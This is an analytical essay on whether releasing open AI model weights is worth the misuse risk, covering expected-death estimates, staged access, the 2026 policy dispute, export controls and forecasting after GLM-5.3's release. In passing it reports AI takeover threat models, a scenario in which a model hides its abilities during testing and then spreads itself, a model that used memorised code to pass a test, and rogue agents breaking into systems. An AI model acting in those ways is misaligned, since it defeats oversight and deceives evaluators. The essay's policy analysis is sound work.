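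He estimated that open release would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, "somewhat more than 0.1% per year", of a pandemic like Covid-19, which by his count killed about 30 million people.

But 0.1% of 30 million is only 30,000. To reach 100,000, the release would have to add 0.33 percentage points, or the average pandemic would have to kill 100 million people, or both figures would have to be somewhat higher. Greenblatt doesn't give a breakdown, but he says pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning rare extreme cases account for much of the average. If nine pandemics in ten killed 30 million people and the tenth killed 700 million, the average would be 97 million. He also thinks one attack might inspire others, as mass shootings have. So his total is possible, but about 70% of it depends on assumptions he doesn't quantify.

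Severity matters as much as probability. In Righetti's scenario, discussed earlier, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. The average epidemic kills about 1.4 million people, so this adds 12,000 expected deaths a year. Greenblatt's total is eight times as high, even though he may be assuming a smaller rise in probability.

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million, to allow for the wider economic damage of a pandemic, which puts the cost of 100,000 deaths a year at $100 billion to $1 trillion. To offset that, open weights would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1% more than a hosted version of the same model would. He doubts that they do. Even with 30,000 deaths a year, the required gain would be 0.03% to 0.3%.

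On these grounds alone, he would call the release harmful. But he thinks it would probably do more good than harm, because he is more worried about AI systems taking control from people. He puts the chance of that at roughly 30%, and expects perhaps 20% of people to die from an AI takeover and other causes. Open weights let safety researchers outside the big companies retrain a model freely, study it without its refusals and examine its internals. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do.

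Greenblatt doesn't calculate how much open models would have to help, but his figures imply a very low threshold. Twenty percent of eight billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so a year of open release would offset its 100,000 deaths if it lowered that total by one part in 16,000. A release that raised the takeover risk by the same fraction would add another 100,000 expected deaths. Greenblatt expects that outside researchers would also use open models to speed up AI progress, which he considers probably bad on balance. The conclusion therefore depends on whether open models make a takeover slightly less likely or slightly more likely, and nobody has measured that. It also depends on his high estimate of the danger. If someone expected 0.02% of people to die, open models would have to lower the total by one part in 16 to offset the same 100,000 deaths.

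Greenblatt says the benefits of open release would be much smaller if AI companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He also expects open release to become harmful overall once models can speed up AI research by perhaps 1.5 times, survive and copy themselves without human help, or greatly accelerate the development of new biological weapons.

He does not advocate releasing such models, because that would impose "a large tax in blood" in exchange for an uncertain reduction in a later risk. He would regard a company's release of one as an aggressive act unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. That distinction is reasonable, since the people who would die have not agreed to the trade. But he advises people mainly worried about a takeover not to campaign against release, partly because open models are popular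 and the fight would be politically damaging. He would rather press companies to keep their existing promises, remove virology from the training data, and support better screening of DNA orders. He guesses that removing the data could cut the risk to a half or a third, which would lower his estimate of 100,000 deaths to between 33,000 and 50,000.

One reader replied that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. The objection is serious because it suggests companies could publish small models and withhold large ones, keeping most of the research benefit while avoiding much of the danger. One response in the discussion was that researchers do use models with 70 billion parameters, some of which were fairly close to the best available.

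Another reader pointed out that terrorists seldom try to do as much damage as they could, even though there are cheap ways to do it. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for a probability this low. Others thought 0.1% was too low, or that he had left out some risks. They argued that a pandemic might make society worse at handling AI at a critical time, and that states that can't build a leading model, such as North Korea, could retrain an open one. A dangerous model might also hide its abilities during testing and then spread by itself after release, in which case publishing the weights would cause the takeover that Greenblatt hopes to prevent.

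### How the number of users changes the risk

People who favor open release often argue that teachers and textbooks already spread dangerous knowledge, so if publishing a model's weights is unacceptable, teaching biology must be too. This argument leaves out scale. As with independent attempts, N users who each have a chance q of causing a catastrophe in a year have a 1 − (1 − q)^N chance of causing at least one. With q at one in a million, the results are:

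| Users | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |

A society can reasonably accept the risk in the first row and reject the risk in the last. But the number of users isn't enough to decide on a release. While the risk is small, ten times as many users means about ten times the risk and ten times the benefit, so a release that is worthwhile for 1,000 people is about as worthwhile, per person, for 10,000.

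One exception is a catastrophe so bad that it destroys everything the users have gained. If each user produces one unit of benefit, the expected benefit is then N × (1 − q)^N. With q still at one in a million, this benefit rises to about 368,000 units at a million users and then falls to about 34,000 at five million. The ratio also gets worse with scale if the first users gain the most, as the maintainers of critical software might, or if later users are more dangerous.

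An average chance per user is misleading because nearly all the danger comes from a few people. If a million people used the model in the running example, publishing it would add an average of four in a billion per user to the risk, but the whole increase would come from the 50 groups that attempt an attack. Admitting half of the million at random would halve both the benefit and the added risk, so a developer that wants to improve the ratio between them has to choose whom to admit.

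### Staged and vetted access

Suppose the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and lets only vetted defenders and researchers use the unrestricted model. They gain a fifth of the $10 billion a year that open weights would have brought, and one of the 50 groups of attackers gets through the vetting.

| | Publish the weights | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Extra benefit a year | $10 billion | $2 billion |
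| Added yearly probability | 0.4 points | 0.008 points |
| Expected deaths a year | 4,000 | 80 |
| Net result at $1 million per death | +$6 billion | +$1.9 billion |
| Net result at $10 million per death | −$30 billion | +$1.2 billion |

Vetted access is better than withholding the model entirely, whether the value per death is low or high. Publishing gains more at the low value but loses far more at the high one.

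The result depends on the developer keeping the weights to itself. If it instead gave copies to 200 partners, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of leaking them, the chance of at least one leak would be 18% a year. After a leak, the developer would face the full added risk.

Thinking Machines Lab proposes releasing a model in stages. A developer could start with monitored access to a hosted model, let customers fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and give vetted defenders more freedom, widening access only when the evidence supports it. The company notes that the early stages are difficult because defenders need capable models to prepare, but every expansion of access also adds people who could misuse them. It also says the stages must move quickly, or the lessons will be out of date.

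A first stage that passes without a catastrophe gives a developer almost no information about the risk of one at the next stage. If each user has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe, a trial with 1,000 users has only a 0.1% chance of leading to one, but a release to a million users would probably lead to one. A developer can still learn from a small stage how often people try to misuse the model, whether the safeguards stop them, and how fast defenders repair the weaknesses they find.

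Vetting also gives power to whoever does it. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol in summer 2026 to about 20 organizations that the White House had approved. *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, reported that the list was not public and that nobody could apply to join it. OpenAI said it didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". A hospital or water company that was not on the list had no way to argue for access. Part of the benefit in the table would be lost if the people choosing the users knew little about who needed the model.

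### The dispute over open weights in July 2026

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came close to the best American models, and some US officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's arrival set off an industry campaign to defend open weights.

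Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated July 24, began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, led the effort. Google and OpenAI joined within days, leaving Anthropic the only leading developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

The letter's economic argument is that open weights let startups, universities and ordinary companies build on advanced models without paying top prices for every task. Competition among developers, hosts and chipmakers then lowers costs, and customers can't get locked in to one supplier. These are real benefits over a hosted service and belong in the first term of the calculation.

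On security, it accepts that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that many independent teams will find and fix more weaknesses than a few companies can. It adds that people can also steal or misuse closed models, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. The risk of theft does weaken the case for withholding. If thieves had a 10% chance of stealing the weights at the start of the year and spreading them as widely as a publication would, withholding would lower the risk by 0.36 percentage points instead of 0.4.

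In the running example, defenders using the model would have to stop four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise succeed to cancel the increase. That might happen in cybersecurity if they could repair flaws quickly enough. The letter doesn't mention biology, where stopping that share of attacks would be much harder. It also doesn't consider how much of the defensive benefit vetted access could provide. However, Hugging Face had trouble getting American models to help it respond to a break-in, which shows that closed services can fail defenders too.

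Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied three days later in Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. His second fear is misuse in cyber or biological attacks. Open models may carry more of that risk, but he argues that forbidding American businesses to use them wouldn't reduce it, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

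Amodei supports three measures instead:

- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China
- stopping industrial-scale distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one
- requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for less capable ones

He agrees with much of the letter but rejects its assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while producing and distributing a defense would take years. He wants tests to settle such questions. He adds that the tests would have to be global to be effective, and he thinks China might cooperate because biological weapons threaten it too.

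Amodei's argument about biology is persuasive, but his proposal for testing leaves the hardest part undecided. Test scores don't show how much publishing a model adds to the risk, and he doesn't say what result should prevent a release.

Critics also question the motives of closed developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports a warning by David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules protecting the largest companies from competitors. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, considers Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but adds that restrictions may favor large AI companies and won't stop sophisticated attackers from obtaining advanced capabilities. The signatories have interests too, since Nvidia sells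 the chips that open models run on. These interests are a good reason to have outsiders check both sides' estimates, though they don't show which side is right about the risk.

Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes its own weights, takes a position between the two. Its rule is to choose "the most open option the evidence supports" at each step. The company considers both the model and how prepared the world is for it, so a model it holds back today may become safe enough to publish once defenses improve.

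Under this rule, a developer takes the steps it can reverse before the one it can't, and needs evidence before each step. The rule doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so readers could take it to require a trial with hundreds of volunteers or to accept a small trial that was unlikely to detect anything. To make the rule usable, a developer would have to name in advance the largest added risk it would accept and the result that would show the model's added risk is below that limit.

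### Comparing a model with those already available

Thinking Machines Lab judged Inkling mainly by comparing it with existing open models. For gpt-oss, OpenAI used both this kind of comparison and a fixed threshold. Under either approach, if another company has already published a dangerous model, the next release looks safer.

The European Union uses comparison differently, to exempt some models from independent evaluation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to meeting the legal duties of developers of the most advanced models. It normally requires them to have independent evaluators assess a model. According to the Wikipedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer can avoid this if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.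 The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes a related exemption from publishing summaries of safety documents.

A marginal-risk test and the European exemption differ in which models a developer may use for comparison. Suppose a careless company has published a model that raises each group's chance of success to 4 in 50,000, and a second company's model would raise it to 5 in 50,000. On a marginal-risk test, the second company's release adds only 1 in 50,000 to each group's chance. Under the European exemption, the second company couldn't cite the careless company's model unless that model had met the code's requirements. The European approach gives a poor estimate of what one release will change, but it prevents one company's bad decision from lowering the standard for the next.

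The NTIA's July 2024 report assessed the marginal risk of open weights and advised the US government not to restrict them "at this time" but to keep watching for unacceptable risks, according to Akin Gump's summary, *NTIA Releases Report on Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Two years later, the Trump administration set up a review of advanced models by executive order. It had not published the framework by October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), so it was unclear which models the framework covered. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. This position is compatible with Amodei's statement and with most of the letter, which opposes a ban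 and "premature restrictions" but does not reject tests.

### What export controls can do after publication

Export controls work best on things a government can stop at a border. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling the export of some closed models' weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that this rule did not cover models whose weights were public. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

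On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that the order was lawful, because a customer who sends a question to a hosted model never receives its weights or code. The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Michael Aaron Cody, 2026) argues that the controls were hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 four days after the order.

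The order applied to a hosted service, which its developer could switch off. Published weights are harder to control in law as well as in practice, because American export regulations exempt software that is already widely distributed. China proposed a similar exemption in October 2026, in draft controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but excludes access through websites, apps and APIs, as well as technology that is already public through open-source releases. A government that wants to use such rules against misuse therefore has to act before the weights are published.

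After a model is published, a government can still put pressure on the companies that store and run copies. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. One American proposal, described in the legal publication Lawfare, would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. If this kept ten of the 50 groups in the running example from obtaining a published model, the yearly risk would fall from 0.5% to about 0.42%. The effect would probably be smaller for capable attackers, who can download a copy from a site in another country or get one from someone who has it. Chip controls would also do little about a model that attackers can run on hardware they already own, but could delay the training of a more dangerous one.

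## Checking the estimates against what happened

In late August 2026 Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which came close to Claude Mythos Preview in tests of exploiting software flaws. People had been warning since April about what would happen if a model like Mythos Preview spread, so we can compare forecasts about an open release with what happened in the months after August.

### What people predicted

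The AI researcher Nathan Lambert collected several of the April warnings in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts the *80,000 Hours* podcast, said that if criminals or hostile states got the model, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic expected such capabilities to spread soon and wrote that the fallout for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought attackers would gain zero-day exploits (ways to use flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about) for nearly all software, and wrote that the result "would be chaos".

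Only Wiblin predicted a disaster. Mowshowitz predicted disruption, and Anthropic described a possibility. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* opposed the restrictions on Mythos as excessive, but it also warned that existing defenses for both critical infrastructure and individuals could quickly become inadequate. None of these warnings included a probability, a date or a measure of damage, so Wiblin's "disaster" could mean a national blackout or a month of serious trouble for banks.

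After GLM-5.2 was released in June, Saxe made a more specific forecast in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*. Saxe expected a black market in access to open models, and thought attackers would probably start using largely autonomous hacking agents on a large scale within the year. Saxe argued that attackers gain secrecy by running GLM-5.2 privately, because this leaves none of the logs that can expose their methods and targets when they use a hosted model.

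### Lambert's two posts

Lambert had been skeptical of the warnings from the start. But in an April article in his newsletter Interconnects, *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he conceded that the danger to computer systems was more tangible than the biological risks people had once feared from GPT-4.

In early October he went further, arguing that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos and that, more than a month after its release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He said that if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April, the world would have been "more or less fine". He thought there would have been more incidents as existing trends accelerated, but no sudden jump in risk. He said critics of open models had in effect predicted that these models would cripple the world's computer infrastructure, and that the critics were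 "set up to be wrong".

Later that month, companies disclosed so many serious flaws that people began calling it "Black October". Hackers also robbed the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. On October 25, Lambert and Florian Brand asked in a podcast episode, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, whether they had been wrong and what would change their minds.

Lambert answered on October 30 that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it because he isn't a cybersecurity expert. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry handles software, and he gave more credit to people who had predicted a period of instability. But the trouble had so far been limited to companies that run large digital products. He also noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit that Epoch AI built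 with GLM-5.3, for example, an attacker would still have to get people to visit a particular website.

This revision is reasonable, but "more or less fine" was as hard to score as "disaster". If Lambert had written down in September how many breaches would count as not fine, he could have checked the number in October.

Even with better definitions, his argument would still have a problem, because he used what happened after August to judge a release in April. By August, defenders had had nearly five months to find and repair flaws with Mythos Preview. If September was quiet, that may be because Anthropic had withheld the model.

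GLM-5.3 may also be an imperfect substitute for Mythos. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a test of finding planted flaws, in which the security firm Irregular found that code memorized from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs it examined. A model that relies on memorized code may do worse on private software that wasn't in its training data. But Irregular had already found the same pattern in closed models, so this doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is weaker than they are.

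The first two months count against the forecasts that gave the highest chance of failure. Suppose one forecaster gave a 30% chance that infrastructure would fail on a large scale within two months of the release, and another gave 1%. After two months without such a failure, someone who had trusted them equally should lower their confidence in the first forecaster from 50% to 41%. Quiet periods are weak evidence about very rare events, so a forecaster who gave 0.5% a year has almost nothing to revise.

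### Attacks from September to December

On November 3, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that, at that point, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge in newly found flaws.

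Three weeks later the agency announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the rise largely to hacking software built for security testers, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", and said that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Security companies were also tracking a rise (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*).

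The NCSC's two statements are compatible, because attackers can use AI on old weaknesses while mostly ignoring new ones. The agency dated the rise from September but didn't announce it until late November, so early October, when Lambert wrote his first post, was too soon to look for it.

Figures from Japan suggest a steeper increase. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reports that the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in spring. That is about eight times the daily rate in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. One flaw in a popular product can produce hundreds of reports, so the number of separate attacks may be lower than 830.

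On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (December 2026). These campaigns are closer to the catastrophic events that matter most for a release decision, although targeting a power company is still far from cutting off a country's electricity.

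The security firm VulnCheck, which counts flaws rather than attacks, found that more than 100,000 had entered the public record in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, Clubic, November 2026). VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%. If that share is constant, the number of exploited flaws has at least doubled, from fewer than 700 in 2025 to more than 1,400 in 2026.

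### Which model the attackers used

None of these figures separates GLM-5.3 from other models. The NCSC blamed open models in general and resold access to hosted ones. The tool it singled out, Artex, is a framework for directing AI agents, not a model.

When investigators name the model used in a case, it tends to be a closed one. The hacker whom Uren described, for example, used two closed models. McElroy (2026) reports in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* that the organization Tech Against Terrorism linked ChatGPT to research by an Al Qaeda-aligned group before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025.

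Such cases don't show that closed models do more harm. If Saxe is right about logs, investigators will find it much easier to identify a hosted model than a private copy. Suppose attackers carry out 100 attacks with closed models and 100 with open ones, and investigators can name the model in 60% of the closed-model attacks and 10% of the open-model attacks. They will publish 60 cases involving closed models and ten involving open models, so open models will account for only a seventh of the published cases despite being used in half the attacks. An analyst could correct for this by dividing each count by its identification rate, but someone would have to measure those rates. Testers could do so by staging attacks with known models and recording how often investigators name the right one.

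Even proof that an attacker used a particular model wouldn't show that the attack would have failed without it. In the running example, all 50 groups use the published model, so every successful attack involves it. But the yearly risk is 0.5% with the release and 0.1% without it, so one in five of those attacks would have succeeded anyway. Investigators who examined a single attack couldn't tell whether it would have succeeded without the model.

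People can use the phrase "AI attack" loosely, as the Binance theft shows. The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026) that hackers took about $6.3 billion and that the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers hijacked an AI tool, but it belonged to Binance, and the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps needed no AI. A count of AI-related thefts would probably include this one, though it is no evidence that an open model helped anyone.

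### Other changes in the same months

Nobody can observe what would have happened in autumn 2026 if GLM-5.3 had not been released. If we simply compared spring with autumn, we would attribute the effects of everything else that changed to the release.

Irregular had seen the same progress in multi-stage attacks among closed models, beginning with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. In December 2026, the NCSC published another warning, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, about frontier models in general. Attackers who bought access from illegal resellers could benefit from the progress in closed models without downloading anything.

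People also got better at using existing models. Lawfare noted in June that researchers were becoming better at finding bugs with open models, and attackers have presumably improved too. New software and skills can therefore increase harm months after a release, which makes it hard to say when the release's effect begins.

Detection and reporting probably changed as well. If investigators recognized 20% of AI-assisted attacks in spring and 40% in autumn, the recorded number would double with no increase in attacks. AI agents acting on their own, rather than people misusing them, caused some of the breaches. *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026) reports that rogue agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into hundreds of corporate and government systems during the year.

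### A better comparison

A stronger test would sort attacks by the kind of model the attacker used and compare the numbers before and after publication. Attacks with closed models would then give some idea of how much attacks with open models would have grown anyway. With invented figures:

| Attacks per month | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| With open models | 20 | 90 |
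| With closed models | 40 | 80 |

Attacks with closed models doubled. If attacks with open models would also have doubled without the release, there would have been 40, so the release added 50.

But some attackers may have switched from closed models to open ones. Suppose 20 of the 90 attacks with open models would otherwise have used a closed model. Without the release, closed models would then have been used in 100 attacks, 2.5 times the original number. The same growth would have produced 50 attacks with open models, for a total of 150. The actual total was 170, so the release added 20. An analyst who ignored switching would overstate the effect by a factor of 2.5.

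Choosing the "before" period is also difficult. Lambert's lecture slides *Open Language Models* (2026) date GLM-5.2 to June, Kimi K3 to July and GLM-5.3 to August, so the months before each release already include the effects of the previous one.

Analysts could learn more from attacks that depend on something the new model does much better than its predecessors. GLM-5.3 can turn a published patch into a working exploit, so an analyst could measure how soon attackers begin using a flaw after its patch is published. If that interval shrank sharply after August for software the model handles well, but stayed the same for software it handles badly, the release would be a likely cause. The NCSC's remark that the weaknesses weren't new is evidence against the flood of secret flaws that Mowshowitz expected, but it doesn't rule out faster attacks on recently patched flaws.

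Whatever measure they use, forecasters should write down their predictions and scoring rules before the release, because small differences in wording can decide the result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts forecast when a government would restrict the release of a model. The American order that cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 didn't count, because Anthropic had already released both. Without a written rule, forecasters could have disagreed about whether to count it.

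Such a rule would improve the NCSC's forecast, made last November in *Cyber chief*, that Britain would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The deadline is useful, but a generous reader could say that campaigns like those in the FBI's warning already satisfy the forecast. A forecast that attackers would use AI to cut off power to at least 100,000 British homes for a day would be much easier to score. The NCSC has also published projections of the threat to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*.

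### From common attacks to rare ones

We could learn little about the rarest attacks from even a perfect count of ordinary ones unless the two have the same causes. Suppose the running example's 0.001 expected events a year consist of 0.0002 from ordinary criminal attacks that get out of control and 0.0008 from groups that want to cause a catastrophe. If ordinary attacks triple and nothing else changes, the total rises to 0.0014, an increase of 40%. If the same tools also triple the number of catastrophes those groups cause, the total triples to 0.003.

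In its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change hostile actors' goals fundamentally but highly likely to make those actors faster and more efficient. Most criminals want money, and being able to rob more companies gives them no obvious reason to black out a city. The link to biological attacks is weaker still, because a thief's success at breaking into computers has almost no bearing on whether a novice can make a virus.

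The number of ordinary attacks can be a poor guide to the number of very damaging ones, even when all the attacks belong to one family. Suppose 1,000 attacks a year each do at least $1 million of damage, and attacks become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage. On average, one attack a year will then do at least $1 billion of damage. Now suppose AI triples the number of attacks to 3,000, but most of the new ones are small, so attacks become 16 times rarer with each tenfold increase in damage. The expected number of billion-dollar attacks then falls to about 0.73 a year. An analyst therefore needs to track how damage is distributed as well as how many attacks there are.

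Waiting for evidence is more acceptable for some risks than for others. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that society can wait to see whether criminals use open models to hack people, because it would notice billions of dollars of damage and could respond. A superintelligent AI planning to take control would hide until it was ready. A terrorist with a biological weapon is far less capable, but the first clear sign of a successful attack could still be an epidemic.

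### Near-misses and precursors

Analysts can learn faster by counting attackers who complete some of the steps. In the five-step version of the running example, each group has an 11.5% chance of passing each step without the release and a 15.8% chance with it. The table gives the expected number of groups a year that get through the first steps. It also gives roughly how many years of counting it would take to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the higher risk, if that risk is the true one.

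| Steps passed | Groups a year without release | Groups a year with release | Years of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.7 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Two | 0.66 | 1.26 | 14 |
| Three | 0.08 | 0.20 | 43 |
| All five | 0.001 | 0.005 | 740 |

The last column comes from the likelihood ratio for a count. If n groups reach a stage in one year, the ratio is

(λ₁ / λ₀)ⁿ × exp(λ₀ − λ₁)

where λ₀ and λ₁ are the expected numbers without and with the release. The effect on the first step is small, but so many more groups reach it that the evidence builds up about 90 times as fast as it does from completed attacks.

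These figures assume that the authorities notice every group. If they notice only one in ten, each wait is ten times as long, and even the check that counts groups passing the first step takes 80 years. Counting groups at the early steps may also miss a model's effect, because a model that helps only with the final step would not change how many groups pass the earlier ones.

The most informative near-misses are those in which an attacker gets past a step that used to stop nearly everyone. For example, an inexperienced group might hack into the controls of a power station before defenders stop it, or an untrained person might complete biological work that normally requires an expert. Investigators would need to record which model the attacker used, what it contributed, and why the attempt failed.

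The cases reported so far are less informative than that. In *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), Antonia Juelich reports that former members of the terrorist group Boko Haram told her in interviews that they had begun using AI years ago. Their accounts are good evidence that terrorists will adopt AI, but they predate GLM-5.3, so they can't show what its release changed. Juelich also cites a test by the US Government Accountability Office in which four hosted models, including ChatGPT and Claude, produced viable plans for terrorist attacks. If closed services already give this much help, an open model adds less, at least for planning.

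*"Tell me how to make a bomb" Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from the counter-terrorism research center ICCT, begins with a teenager whom police in Montreal arrested in late August on suspicion of planning a school attack. The police allege that the teenager may have used AI in the planning. An arrest like this is a near-miss, but it can help estimate risk only once investigators disclose what the AI contributed.

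### The Belfer Center's nine predictions

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026), by Casper, Kamachee and colleagues at Harvard's Belfer Center, examines in advance how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an attack. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack may occur.

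Stephen Casper told Pazzanese that a major event is a terrorist incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The group took these thresholds from existing AI laws. Setting them in advance prevents some disputes about what counts, but not all. The Binance theft, for instance, was far above $1 billion, but it was a robbery and would be hard to call terrorism.

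Casper expects a very large attack to come from either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack through a well-protected closed model would count against this prediction. But the prediction does little to settle the dispute over publishing weights, because an attack through either an open-weight model or a poorly protected closed one would fit it equally well.

A forecast would be more useful if it attached a probability to each possibility. Suppose one forecaster gives an 80% chance that the first major attack will involve an open model, and another gives 40%. If the attack does involve one, the odds in favor of the first forecaster over the second double. If it doesn't, they fall to a third of what they were.

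The predictions also describe how an attack would happen, not how often, so they can't show whether the yearly risk is 0.1% or 0.5%. Casper hopes the work will help prevent the first attack or, failing that, lead to a better-informed discussion afterwards, so that governments and companies can prevent a second.
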